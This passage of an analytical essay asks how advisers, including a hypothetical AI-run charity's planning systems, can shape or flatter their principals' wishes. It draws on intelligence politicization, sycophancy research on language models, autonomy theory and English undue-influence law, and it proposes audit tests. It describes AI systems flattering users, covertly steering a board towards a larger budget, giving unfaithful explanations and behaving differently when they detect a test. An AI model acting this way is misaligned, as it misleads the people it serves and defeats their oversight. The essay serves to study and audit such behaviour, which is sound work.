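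Human departments also have rivals. In Ireland, every spending proposal passes through the Department of Finance before it reaches the cabinet. Its officials briefed Charlie McCreevy, the finance minister from 1997 to 2004, so thoroughly that he often knew other ministers' proposals as well as they did. An AI-run charity could set up a finance office to challenge its planners, but if both used the same model, they might well leave out the same things.

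Leaks provide another check, though leakers act in their own interest. In 2011, ministers in two big Irish departments briefed reporters against planned cuts. An AI-run charity may have no employee left to call a reporter. Human officials also retire, quarrel and change jobs, so a minister who stays long enough hears different views. An AI-run organization might use the same model in every office for years, then have all its advice change at once when the vendor updates the model.

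Rotation would help such a board only if new members were fairly independent. Suppose the charity replaces its whole board every year with people who initially want to spend 40 million. If they move halfway towards the organization's 80 million at each six-monthly meeting, they want to spend 70 million by the time they leave, compared with 77.5 million for a board that stays two years. But new members know less and may defer more. If they close 70% of the gap at each meeting, they reach 76.4 million within a year, almost as much as the two-year board.

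Letting the organization draw up the shortlist of new members could even make matters worse. The board would do better to recruit its own successors and replace a few members at a time, so that members who remember the nursing shortage can brief the newcomers before the organization does.

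## What happens when advisers fit their reports to what leaders want?

A department can persuade its minister to adopt its view, but it can also learn what the minister already thinks and report that back with supporting evidence. The best-documented cases come from intelligence agencies, whose analysts are supposed to tell leaders the truth whether or not it suits them. Scholars call this failure politicization, which Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, defines as manipulating intelligence estimates to reflect policy preferences.

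### Four ways to bend a report

Direct pressure is the easiest kind to recognize. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) recalls working as a junior analyst in Baghdad in March 2005. A general due to speak to the president in an hour sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph of rising attacks, and Curlee printed the new version.

Analysts can also work out what will please leaders without being told. They notice which questions come back and who gets invited to meetings. According to War on the Rocks, former intelligence official Mark Lowenthal counts it as a type of politicization when analysts change later reports after repeated negative reactions.

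Leaders may instead leave the reports unchanged and use only the ones they like. Or analysts may slant their reports to promote policies they favour. President Nixon suspected the CIA of this. In Rovner's account, Nixon saw the agency as a bastion of northeastern liberals who wanted to sabotage his foreign policy.

All four could happen at the clinic charity. The board's chair could order the planners to delete the nursing vacancies, or the planners could drop them because the chair frowned at them last year. The board could quote only the favorable papers to donors. The planners could exaggerate the waiting lists because they want more clinics.

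### A wish that produces its own evidence

When advisers anticipate what a leader wants, their reports look like independent confirmation of what the leader already hoped. Suppose the charity's board hopes to build in a new region and asks three planning teams whether enough nurses live there. An honest team says yes 80% of the time when there are enough nurses and 20% of the time when there aren't. If the board starts out 50% sure and honest teams err independently, three yeses should make it more than 98% sure.

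Now suppose each team knows what the board hopes for and turns half of its noes into yeses. Each team then says yes 90% of the time when there are enough nurses and 60% of the time when there aren't. If all three teams say yes, the board should be only 77% sure there are enough nurses, but a board that thinks the teams are honest will still be 98% sure. A region without enough nurses gets three yeses about 22% of the time. With honest teams, that would happen less than 1% of the time.

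A no is still as informative as before, but the board hears fewer of them. If the board's growing confidence leads the teams to change even more noes to yeses, the next round of agreement will be weaker evidence, even though the board will find it more convincing.

### Distance and closeness

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, wanted to protect analysts by keeping them apart from the people they advised. Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* explains that Kent thought good administration could fix most problems of putting analysts under policy officials, but could not stop analysis from being skewed to fit those officials' wishes and fears. Kent also wanted analysts to seek guidance on what leaders needed to know, and he conceded that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close. In later years he stressed independence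 more, warning that analysts who went "downtown" would "begin to serve power rather than truth".

Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, thought analysts had become too detached. He complained that they knew how every government worked except their own, and wanted them "down in the trenches with the policymakers". His critics thought this carried the risk Kent feared. The National Interest's *Harold P. Ford and the Integrity of Intelligence* recounts how Ford, a CIA veteran, opposed Gates's nomination as director in 1991, accusing him of politicizing analysis to fit the policymakers' view of the Soviet Union. Gates denied the charge and was confirmed.

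The political scientist Richard Betts argues that useful analysis can't be wholly detached, because leaders don't read answers to questions they haven't asked. According to The American Interest (2007), he thinks leaders ignore intelligence more often than they misuse it. He quotes Robert Jervis's remark that it is easy "to keep intelligence pure when it is irrelevant". Betts wants analysts to address leaders' real concerns while keeping their conclusions honest.

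An AI-run charity could try to combine the two by giving its planning system the board's question but not the answer the board hopes for. This is hard to do with human staff, who hear informally what the board wants, and it would also be hard with software if the same system wrote the board's minutes.

### Why leaders press for agreement

Leaders can ignore intelligence estimates they dislike, but some risk a scandal by trying to change them. Rovner argues that they do this to win support at home for controversial policies they have committed to. An intelligence agency is unusually persuasive because the public assumes it knows secrets.

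This "oversell" model predicts that pressure will come after a commitment. Rovner tested it by comparing pairs of cases. President Johnson, for example, first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and later politicized it. Nixon and Ford had different relations with their agencies, but both politicized estimates of Soviet strength (under Ford, through the 1976 Team B exercise). Rovner found that domestic politics explained the cases better than the leaders' personalities or the agencies' organization. Six cases can't establish a general law, but if the model is right, the charity's board should ask for a frank estimate before it announces a plan to donors.

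He also describes a failure that can occur without pressure, which he calls excessive harmony. In 1973 Israeli leaders and their military intelligence shared a theory that Egypt would not attack without long-range bombers and missiles. Front-line commanders issued warnings from 24 September, but Israel took no steps to mobilize until 5 October, the day before the attack.

### Iraq's weapons

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had chemical weapons and was working on biological and nuclear ones. United Nations inspectors spent years dismantling these programmes despite Iraqi obstruction, and left in 1998. In August 2002, as the Bush administration moved towards war, Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly there was no doubt that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. US intelligence agencies had not yet written a full joint estimate. Senators, not the White House, asked for one in September, and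 the agencies finished it in about three weeks.

The estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Some of the evidence was very weak. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball had invented his account of mobile biological laboratories, and the CIA did not interview him until 2004. The nuclear case relied partly on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Two of the four agencies that analysed all the evidence thought the tubes were for enriching uranium. The other two, including the Energy Department, which had nuclear experts, thought they probably were not. The estimate could still attribute the enrichment view to "most agencies" because it also counted two agencies that mainly collect intelligence.

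The public saw even fewer of these doubts. In May, a White House committee had asked for a public paper, and the CIA released it three days after the secret estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two documents.

| Subject | Secret estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge" that the programme is active | The programme is active |
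| Chemical stocks | Probably 100 to 500 tons, with "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tons |
| Aluminium tubes | Names the Energy Department as disagreeing | Says that "some" specialists disagree |
| Drones | Probably for biological weapons, though Air Force intelligence disagrees | Most analysts think they are probably for biological weapons |

The intelligence officer in charge told the committee that he had cut phrases such as "we judge" for style, because nobody had decided whose name the paper would carry. Even if that was his reason, readers took judgments for facts. Congress authorized war that month, and the invasion began in March 2003. Searchers found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

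### What the inquiries asked

The Senate committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people, and in July 2004 the committee reported finding no evidence that officials had tried to coerce, influence or pressure analysts to change their judgments about Iraq's weapons. The Robb-Silberman commission, which President Bush had appointed, agreed in March 2005. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* quotes the commission's finding that analysts "universally agreed" that political pressure had never made them alter a judgment. But the commission added that the analysts worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom".

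In Britain, the Butler review of July 2004 found no deliberate distortion, and no sign that officials had pulled the joint intelligence assessments towards policy. But it criticized the government's public dossier of September 2002 for leaving out warnings about how thin the intelligence was. It also recommended that the chair of the committee that writes the intelligence assessments be "demonstrably beyond influence", and so probably in their last post.

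The American inquiries left out much of what officials had done. The Senate committee postponed the question of whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence, and the White House refused to show it the president's daily briefs. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* notes that the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the assessments. Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that when the Senate committee returned to the matter in 2008, it concluded that the intelligence available at the time did not support several of the administration's claims about Iraq's weapons.

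The committee's Democrats had already disputed the 2004 finding. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reports that many analysts had described feeling pressure, especially over links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, where officials repeatedly had them review old reports again. None said the pressure had changed a conclusion, and many took it as a demand to make sure they had missed nothing.

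Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the region from 2000 to 2005, was responsible for the public paper. In a 2006 *Foreign Affairs* essay, he argued that asking analysts whether anyone had pressured them would catch only the crudest politicization. Analysts who had yielded without noticing would truthfully say no, and those who had noticed would have good reason not to admit it. Pillar thought officials had influenced analysts largely through the questions they chose to ask. Repeated requests about al-Qaeda took up analysts' time and produced many reports, which made the link look more substantial than it was. Slate's *The Big Idea* similarly objected that the 2005 commission counted only blunt corruption of analysts as politicization.

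Minutes of a July 2002 British government meeting, leaked in 2005, support the critics, though they record only one official's impression. The head of Britain's foreign intelligence service reported after a visit to Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concludes more cautiously that the shift from earlier assessments to the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

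Political pressure probably doesn't explain why analysts believed in the weapons, since intelligence services in countries that opposed the war believed in them too. Betts thinks the estimate was the proper one to make from the available evidence, and that its main failing was sounding too certain. A climate in which everyone knew the desired answer better explains why doubts were missing than why analysts believed in the weapons. The inquiries can largely rule out direct orders, but analysts' denials don't exclude the possibility that they anticipated what leaders wanted.

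### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the second Trump administration asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the U.S. intelligence agencies, whether Venezuela's government had sent the gang Tren de Aragua into the United States. Curlee, then on the White House's national security staff, writes that she relayed the request. A yes would have supported the administration's use of a 1798 law to deport Venezuelans. The council concluded that the government was not directing the gang.

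Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, fired the council's acting chair and another senior analyst that May. Curlee says Gabbard's chief of staff had pressed the chair to "rethink" the finding. The firings followed the assessment, as Betts (2025) also reports in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*. Critics say she fired them because of the assessment, while the administration says it is ridding the agencies of politicization.

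The administration accuses earlier officials of slanting the assessment that Russia interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. A CIA review found faults in how the agencies had produced it, including a rushed timetable, and Curlee accepts that these were real problems. But a bipartisan Senate investigation had upheld the assessment. Gabbard also claims that President Obama ordered a narrative he "knew to be false", but this remains an allegation, and Betts expected such charges to fail.

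In July 2026 Trump said in a televised address that China had interfered in the 2020 election, citing newly declassified raw reports. The intelligence agencies had jointly concluded that China did not try to affect the result. Curlee describes Trump's claim as selective use of material that analysts had not yet weighed.

Outsiders know about the Venezuelan dispute partly because the council's acting chair held firm and lost his job. If an AI-run organization retrained a system whose reports displeased the board, there might be no dismissal to draw outsiders' attention.

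### Sycophancy in language models

Researchers call a language model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy. This can result from ordinary training. People choose which of two answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, training can strengthen the language model's tendency to agree without anyone intending it.

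In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had become too agreeable. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. The Robb-Silberman commission saw a similar problem in the president's daily intelligence reports, which it said seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep "the First Customer" interested (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

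In *ELEPHANT*, Myra Cheng, Sunny Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on moral conflicts, presenting each from both sides. In 48% of cases, the models told whichever party was asking that they were not in the wrong. An adviser with a consistent view of the conflict could not have reassured both parties.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) had more than 3,000 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered only the challenging one biased. Claude.ai users likewise gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their judgment.

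These experiments tested models from 2025 or earlier on personal quarrels and political questions, so they don't show how often a current planning system would flatter a board. But they suggest a board can't rely on its own sense of which adviser is biased.

### A board that never changes its mind

Suppose the board initially wants to spend 40 million on expansion, but would want to spend only 20 million if it understood the shortage of nurses. The table shows three organizations after two years, each of which spends exactly what the board approves. The first reports the shortage, the second gives the board reasons for whatever it already thinks, and the third steers the board towards 80 million, as before.

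| What the organization does | Board wants, in millions | Gap from present wish | Gap from first wish | Gap from informed wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the shortage | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Agrees with the board | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steers towards 80 | 77.5 | 0 | 37.5 | 57.5 |

Influence can therefore entrench a principal's wishes as well as redirect them. The board wants 40 million only because it believes that nurses will staff the clinics, and the flattering organization has helped sustain that belief, so it isn't serving the board by leaving the wish unchanged. Yet the flattering organization looks the most faithful of the three when judged against the board's first wish, and the honest one seems to have drifted.

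It is easier for an auditor to test whether software fits its reports to what leaders want than to test whether people do. The auditor could run two copies of the planning system on the same facts, telling one that the board favours a budget of 20 million and the other that it favours 80 million. If the recommended budgets follow the stated wishes, the board has been reading its own opinion in its papers. The auditor would have to withhold the board's real minutes from both copies and make the request look routine, because a system that recognized the test might answer more carefully than it does for the board.

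## When is an approval the principal's own?

An organization can move a board from 40 million to nearly 80 million, or keep it at 40 million by telling the board what it hopes to hear. So how much the board's wishes change doesn't show whether they are its own. Philosophers of autonomy, or self-government, have two main kinds of test for this. A procedural test is based on how a person reflects on a wish, whatever its content, and a historical test is based on how the person came to have it. Both draw partly on an older argument about people who learn to want only what they can get.

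### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour grapes*, the title chapter of a 1983 book, to criticize utilitarianism as a standard for public decisions. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he expected to go without them. Yet if a policy is good when it satisfies people's wants, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. Elster called such wants adaptive preferences and thought they could hardly justify the arrangement that produced them.

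Elster was less worried about character planning, in which people knowingly train themselves to want what they can have. A runner with a bad knee, for example, might take up swimming and work at enjoying it. Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) shows that the line between character planning and sour grapes is hard to draw. Both processes have causes. The fox's change of taste is unconscious, but so is the process that makes people hungry, and nobody thinks hunger makes a wish for dinner suspect.

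People can also settle for second best without adapting. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, points out that a fox who walks away still believing the grapes are sweet has kept his old preference. He has adapted only if he would now turn down grapes within his reach. A board that approves 80 million only because its papers left out the 40 million plan hasn't adapted either. Its preference is adaptive if it would now choose 80 over a workable plan for 40 and came to prefer 80 because 40 was never available. Offering the board the 40 million plan would test only the first condition.

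### Institutions that shape wishes

The economist Amartya Sen met the same difficulty when he studied poverty. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although Indian widows were often badly deprived. Sen concluded that people who have learned to expect little may not complain, so their contentment is a poor measure of how well they live. He proposed looking instead at their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as being well fed.

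The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not think of this as a wrong until a government programme encouraged them to. She listed ten central capabilities that governments should secure whatever their citizens have come to accept. Such a list can show that a hungry person is badly off, but it can't settle whether a charity's board should prefer many clinics or fewer, better-staffed ones.

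Ordinary institutions shape preferences too. Economists call a preference endogenous when the system they are studying helps to produce it. Samuel Bowles argued in a 1998 article that markets and other institutions affect what people want as well as what they get, for example through the habits people learn at work and the values they pass on to their children. In later work he discussed an experiment in Haifa, Israel, where six day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents nearly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, apparently because parents had come to treat lateness as something they could buy.

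The centres had wanted the opposite. A charity that reports its cost per village every quarter might also unintentionally teach its board to think of health care as coverage bought at a price. How strongly AI systems can shape preferences in this way is uncertain. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes their ability to reshape human preferences as poorly understood, and cites clinical reports of delusions linked to long chatbot conversations as an extreme case.

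### Sensible adaptation and the risk of overruling people

Adapting is often reasonable. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth acting on, and that we can identify them by asking whether the person would endorse them on reflection. A board that comes to prefer small clinics after learning how few nurses the region has has adapted sensibly. Dale Dorsey went further, arguing that if the usual examples are troubling, adaptation can't be the reason. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some adaptive preferences do involve a mistake, because people change the meaning of the reasons behind them. A board might make this mistake if it once used "quality" to mean that patients recovered and now uses it to mean that they live near a clinic.

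The label can also give outsiders an excuse to override people. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, the philosopher Serene Khader lists mistakes that would-be helpers make, such as assuming that a choice among bad options shows what someone most wants, or that an unfamiliar way of life is a deprived one. Khader counts a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and might change under scrutiny and in better conditions. She doesn't think such preferences show a lack of autonomy, and she wants helpers to work out any changes together with the people concerned. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Khader bases her conclusion about whether people are in fact autonomous on what it would be respectful or useful to tell them.

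Qizilbash's *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* raises a related worry about theories that count only desires that meet a demanding standard. The tougher the standard, the easier it is to justify policies that ignore what people actually want.

Enoch separates two things that people mean by autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word on a matter, and nonalienation is having it settled in line with one's own deep commitments. A woman who freely enters a marriage that an unjust society has taught her to want is still sovereign over the choice, and stopping her would violate that sovereignty. A board whose wish for 80 million came from slanted papers likewise keeps its right to decide. The auditor's doubts concern nonalienation, so they are a reason to investigate and inform the board, but not a reason for the organization to disobey it.

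### Wanting to want it

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known procedural test in 1971. People have desires about their desires, and on Frankfurt's view, a person acts on a desire of their own when they want that desire to move them. An addict who takes a drug while wanting not to be moved by the craving is therefore not acting on a desire of his own, whereas an addict who is content with his addiction is.

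An auditor could apply the test by asking each member of the charity's board, in private, whether they stand by the priorities behind the vote. This would catch members who voted for 80 because the meeting had run late, or who felt pushed and regretted it. (Boards have no single mind, so the auditor may find that five members endorse the wish and four don't.)

The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin added a condition of independence. The person must endorse the desire, and nothing may have subverted the reflection that led to the endorsement. His examples include hypnotic suggestion and subliminal influence. He admitted he had no general account of which influences subvert reflection and which improve it.

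The condition is needed because someone who can shape a wish can often shape the endorsement too. Marilyn Friedman imagines a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be rid of such disobedient feelings. Under Frankfurt's test, the wish to obey counts as her own, though her reluctance to wash the dishes may be her freest desire. Enoch considers a woman who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and who approves of this at every level of reflection. Her complete approval is a sign of how thoroughly her society has shaped her.

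Two years of site visits and planning conversations could have a similar effect on the charity's board. Besides learning to care about the number of villages reached, members might learn to admire boldness. A member who still felt uneasy about staffing would then dismiss the feeling as timidity and tell the auditor she was glad to have outgrown it.

This leads to the regress problem. If a wish is a member's own only because a higher wish endorses it, the higher wish seems to need an endorsement too, and so on without end. If the chain stops, it stops at a wish that nothing endorses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) adds that people seem able to step back from any attitude, including their highest ideals and long-term plans. Frankfurt first replied that a decisive commitment ends the chain. Later, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*,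 he appealed to satisfaction, meaning that the person feels no restlessness or resistance about the motive. This stops the regress, but a patient influencer produces the same calm.

AI researchers already use tests of this kind. When Sharma and colleagues had language models look for distorted values in chatbot conversations, they told the models to exclude cases of genuine moral learning. A user counted as having learned if she reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and felt that the result represented her own values. The rule sensibly avoids flagging people who changed their minds for good reasons, but it would also fail to flag a board that had moved to 80 million and was happy with that figure.

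### How the wish came about

Under John Christman's historical test, proposed in 1991, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her lack of resistance must not come from something that blocks reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

For the charity, this means asking whether members would have objected if they had watched the staff systems write the board papers. Most would surely object to a paragraph on nursing vacancies being cut because last year's version drew awkward questions. Fewer would object to hearing from patients. But members who answer today use the priorities that the process gave them, so the auditor would do better to ask them before the site visits begin which methods they would object to. Enoch's hungry woman is a problem for this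 test too, because a thorough enough upbringing leaves her with no objection to it. Enoch notes that Christman comes close to accepting that she is autonomous.

Alfred Mele's best-known case, from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, concerns two philosophy professors. Ann works extremely hard because of values she developed over many years. Beth is just as talented but has other interests, and the dean wants more publications from her. Without her knowledge, he has brainwashers study Ann and give Beth the same values overnight. Beth now reflects on her new devotion to work and endorses it, just as Ann does. If Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's isn't, the difference has to lie in their histories, because nothing in their present thinking explains it. According to Mele, Beth's devotion isn't her own because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to assess and revise her values, and left her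 with values she can't practically shed.

Mele's case of the professors is persuasive about brainwashing but settles little about board papers. An organization that sends its board figures, stories and arguments is using members' ability to think, though it selects what they think about. A defender of the charity could say that nobody bypassed that ability. A critic could reply that members can't assess a plan they have never seen, so leaving it out does bypass their ability to think, in a small way. The professors differ too much from each other for the case to show whether the defender or the critic is right.

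Colburn argues that a wish is not a person's own when it results from covert influence. An influence is covert when it explains someone's wish but would stop explaining it if the person knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too quickly for anyone to notice. The audience leaves wanting ice cream and thinks this is because ice cream is nice. Once people learn about the frames, they either find reasons of their own to want ice cream or regard the desire as an intrusion. The fox in the fable of the sour grapes is in the same position, since he can't believe that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because they are out of reach.

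An auditor can test this by telling the board that the 40 million figure disappeared from its papers two years ago, then asking it to justify 80 million afresh. A board that can't has probably been under covert influence. Passing the test is weaker evidence of independence, because people can be influenced even when they know how it is being done. The board that approved clinic sites fully understood the selective appraisal behind them, and biased writing assistants shifted the views of people who had been warned. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn hasn't even shown that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences.

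### Every wish has a history

A sceptic could object that nobody chooses the causes of their values. Board members got their values from parents, schools, churches and earlier jobs. If outside causes disqualify a wish, the board's first figure of 40 million was no more its own than 80 million is. Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls incompatibilists, accept a version of this objection. They hold that people don't govern themselves if events beyond their control determine their motives.

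One reply is that causes differ in whether they leave a person able to question what she has learned. Someone who learned thrift from her parents can still notice when it is making her miserable, whereas indoctrination can take that ability away. On this view, the auditor should ask whether the board's wish still responds to reasons, such as whether members would want less if building costs doubled or the new clinics stood empty. This is a useful check, but a wish can respond to new facts and still rest on a starting point that someone else chose, as the keyboard prices based on social security numbers did. The encyclopedia also warns of circularity, because it is hard to describe the reasoning that makes people autonomous without assuming an idea of autonomy.

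Enoch gives a moral answer, suggesting that a preference isn't fully a person's own when injustice towards that person helped cause it. A fox who gives up on grapes because he can't jump high enough has suffered no wrong. But if Aesop had taken away grapes the fox was entitled to, and the fox had then stopped wanting them, his new preference would not be autonomous. Enoch prefers this to judging preferences by their content, because if someone unjustly replaced a person's bad preferences with good ones, the new preferences still wouldn't be that person's own.

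This test suits organizations well because the people who direct them are entitled to certain things from those who work for them. A charity's board, for example, is entitled to the material facts. It is wronged if a paper conceals the nursing vacancies, but not if low building costs change its mind. The board could write these duties down in advance, and an auditor could then look for breaches without having to judge anyone's motives. Giving the board moving, truthful stories from patients for two years would probably breach no duty, however much the stories changed what the board wanted. Some people will think this is the right result, since hearing from patients is part of running clinics, while others will think the test misses the most powerful influence on the board.

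### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

Nora Ammann applies these questions to AI in her essay series *The Value Change Problem*. She argues that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems can increasingly affect which changes happen.

Ammann's examples all end with a person who loves jazz. Jazz bores Daniel, but he suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommendation algorithm starts showing videos about it, and is obsessed a few weeks later. Since the result is the same, any difference in legitimacy must lie in the process. She looks at how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow it, stop it or redirect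 it. Daniel could do all this at any point, and Elsa largely couldn't. Finley is a mixed case, because anyone can close an app, but the company designs its recommendations for profit and they can encourage compulsive viewing.

The charity's board is most like Finley. Nobody forced members to go on site visits, but they didn't choose the sites, and they may have no source of briefings other than the organization. Being able to stop the influence can't be the whole test, though. Parents can't go back to being childless when they notice that a baby is changing what they care about, but most people don't think this makes their new values illegitimate.

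Ammann also warns against preventing legitimate change. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which explicit measures narrow people's attention until they stop noticing anything the measures leave out. A student who thinks only about grades may never discover a love of the subject. A very capable system pursuing a fixed measure would make this worse, because it would ignore everything else more efficiently than people do. If the charity's systems showed the board only spending against its original 40 million and the number of villages reached, members might never learn that they also cared about how patients die. The organization would then have harmed them even though their wishes stayed stable.

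The distinction affects how developers should build software that learns from its principals. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose moral choices changed while a model was learning from them. A developer can treat such changes as noise or give the latest choices more weight, which suits people who are forming a considered view. If the charity's systems learned from board votes, giving recent votes more weight would make the systems follow the board even if they had steered it, and treating changes as noise would make them ignore anything the board had learned. The paper concludes that developers need to know why the preferences changed.

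### How English courts handle it

Judges have long decided cases like these without agreeing on a theory of autonomy. Under the English law of undue influence, a court can cancel a gift or contract because of how one person came to agree to it. In *Huguenin v Baseley* (1807), a widow had given property to a clergyman who managed her affairs. Lord Eldon asked "how the intention was produced", because he thought it was not enough that she had known what she was doing.

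The influence need not be malicious. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), Miss Allcard had joined an Anglican sisterhood and given almost everything she owned to its head, Miss Skinner. The rules told the sisters to obey their superior and not to seek outside advice without her permission. The judges accepted that Miss Skinner had wanted the money for charitable work and had kept none for herself, but they thought Miss Allcard could have recovered what remained of it if she had acted promptly. She lost because she had left the sisterhood in 1879 and did not sue until 1885.

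The leading modern case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the cases of several wives who had offered their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Someone who alleges undue influence normally has to prove it. But if she shows that she trusted the other party with her financial affairs, and that the transaction calls for explanation, the court will usually infer undue influence unless the other side produces good evidence against it. Lawyers call this a shift in the evidential burden of proof. The other side often responds by showing that she had independent advice.

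The rule applies only to transactions that call for explanation. Patients trust their doctors, and it would be absurd to presume undue influence whenever a patient gives her doctor chocolates at Christmas, but leaving her doctor a house would call for explanation. The judges in *Etridge* thought that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts doesn't ordinarily call for explanation, because couples often share their fortunes.

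The charity's board clearly trusts the organization, so an auditor who borrowed this rule would turn to its second element. A budget that doubles in two years, in the direction the organization had favoured in its plans all along, calls for explanation. The organization would then have to provide one, such as clinics that filled within weeks or lower building costs than expected. This avoids the hardest part of the philosophical tests, because the auditor can begin an inquiry without examining the board members' thinking.

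However, the auditor has to add up small changes. If the board closed a tenth of the remaining gap to 80 million at each six-monthly meeting, its budget would never rise by more than 4 million at a time and no single vote would look odd, but after five years the budget would be about 66 million.

A board also differs from Miss Allcard. She gave away her own property, whereas the board is spending money it holds for patients, and the organization gains a larger budget instead of a gift. Courts usually act when someone complains, often after the relationship has broken down. A board that is happy with its organization won't complain, so an auditor or regulator would have to start the inquiry. The consequences should be milder too. If the organization can't explain the change, the board should decide again on better papers, and nobody should simply cancel the budget.

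### The records each test needs

An auditor who wanted to run all these tests on the charity's board would need a large file.

| Test | Question about the move to 80 million | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Do members stand by the priorities behind it? | Private interviews with each member, well away from any briefing |
| Independence | Did anything subvert their reflection? | A full log of briefings, visits and conversations with the planning systems |
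| No objection to the process | Would members have objected if they had watched it? | Every draft of the board papers, including what the systems cut |
| No bypassing | Could members examine and revise the new priority? | The questions members asked and the answers they received |
| No covert influence | Can members defend 80 once they know its history? | A list of the plans and facts that their papers left out |
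| No wrong to the board | Did the organization withhold anything it owed them? | The agreed duties, and what the systems knew at the time |
| Course correction | Could the board have slowed or redirected the change? | Requests for different information, and what happened to them |
| Undue influence | Is there a good explanation for the change? | The board's wishes from the start, and outside data on costs and staffing |

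Apart from the interviews, the agreed duties and the outside data, the organization probably holds all of this evidence and wrote most of it. The minutes may record that "members discussed staffing at length" when one member asked a single question. The list of omitted plans will leave out any that the systems never wrote down. Even the interviews aren't wholly independent, because members refresh their memories from the minutes.

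Asking the systems to explain themselves wouldn't fill the gaps. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's stated reasons can leave out what swayed its answer. When the correct option came first in every example in a prompt, models often picked the first option for the next question too, and justified it without mentioning the pattern. The charity's drafting system might likewise report that it cut the paragraph on nursing vacancies "for length". An auditor learns more by comparing a hundred drafts with the final papers and seeing which paragraphs tend to disappear.

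The charity can protect its drafts against later changes by lodging a copy of each with a regulator on the day the system writes it, but this doesn't show that a draft was honest or complete to begin with. To check that, the auditor needs some records that never passed through the organization, such as members' own notes, nurses' payslips and letters from patients. Where the file has too little evidence, the auditor can follow *Etridge* and count the gap against the organization, since it had the board's trust and was best placed to keep records.

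## Can principals' earlier wishes bind their later selves?

An auditor who doesn't trust the board's present approval could judge the charity by what the board wanted before the charity began to brief it. The board wanted to spend 40 million then, and nothing the charity does later can change that. If the charity led the board to want to spend 190 million, and then spent it, the auditor would find a gap of 150 million between the spending and the board's original wish, but no gap between the spending and its present wish.

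Members were also better placed to judge the organization's influence before it began. They could still phone a head nurse or argue with a regional manager, and site visits had not yet changed their priorities. These are good reasons to keep a record of the first wish, but showing that it should override a later one is much harder.

### The Russian and his wife

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. Then he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later he loses them and asks her to revoke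 the document.

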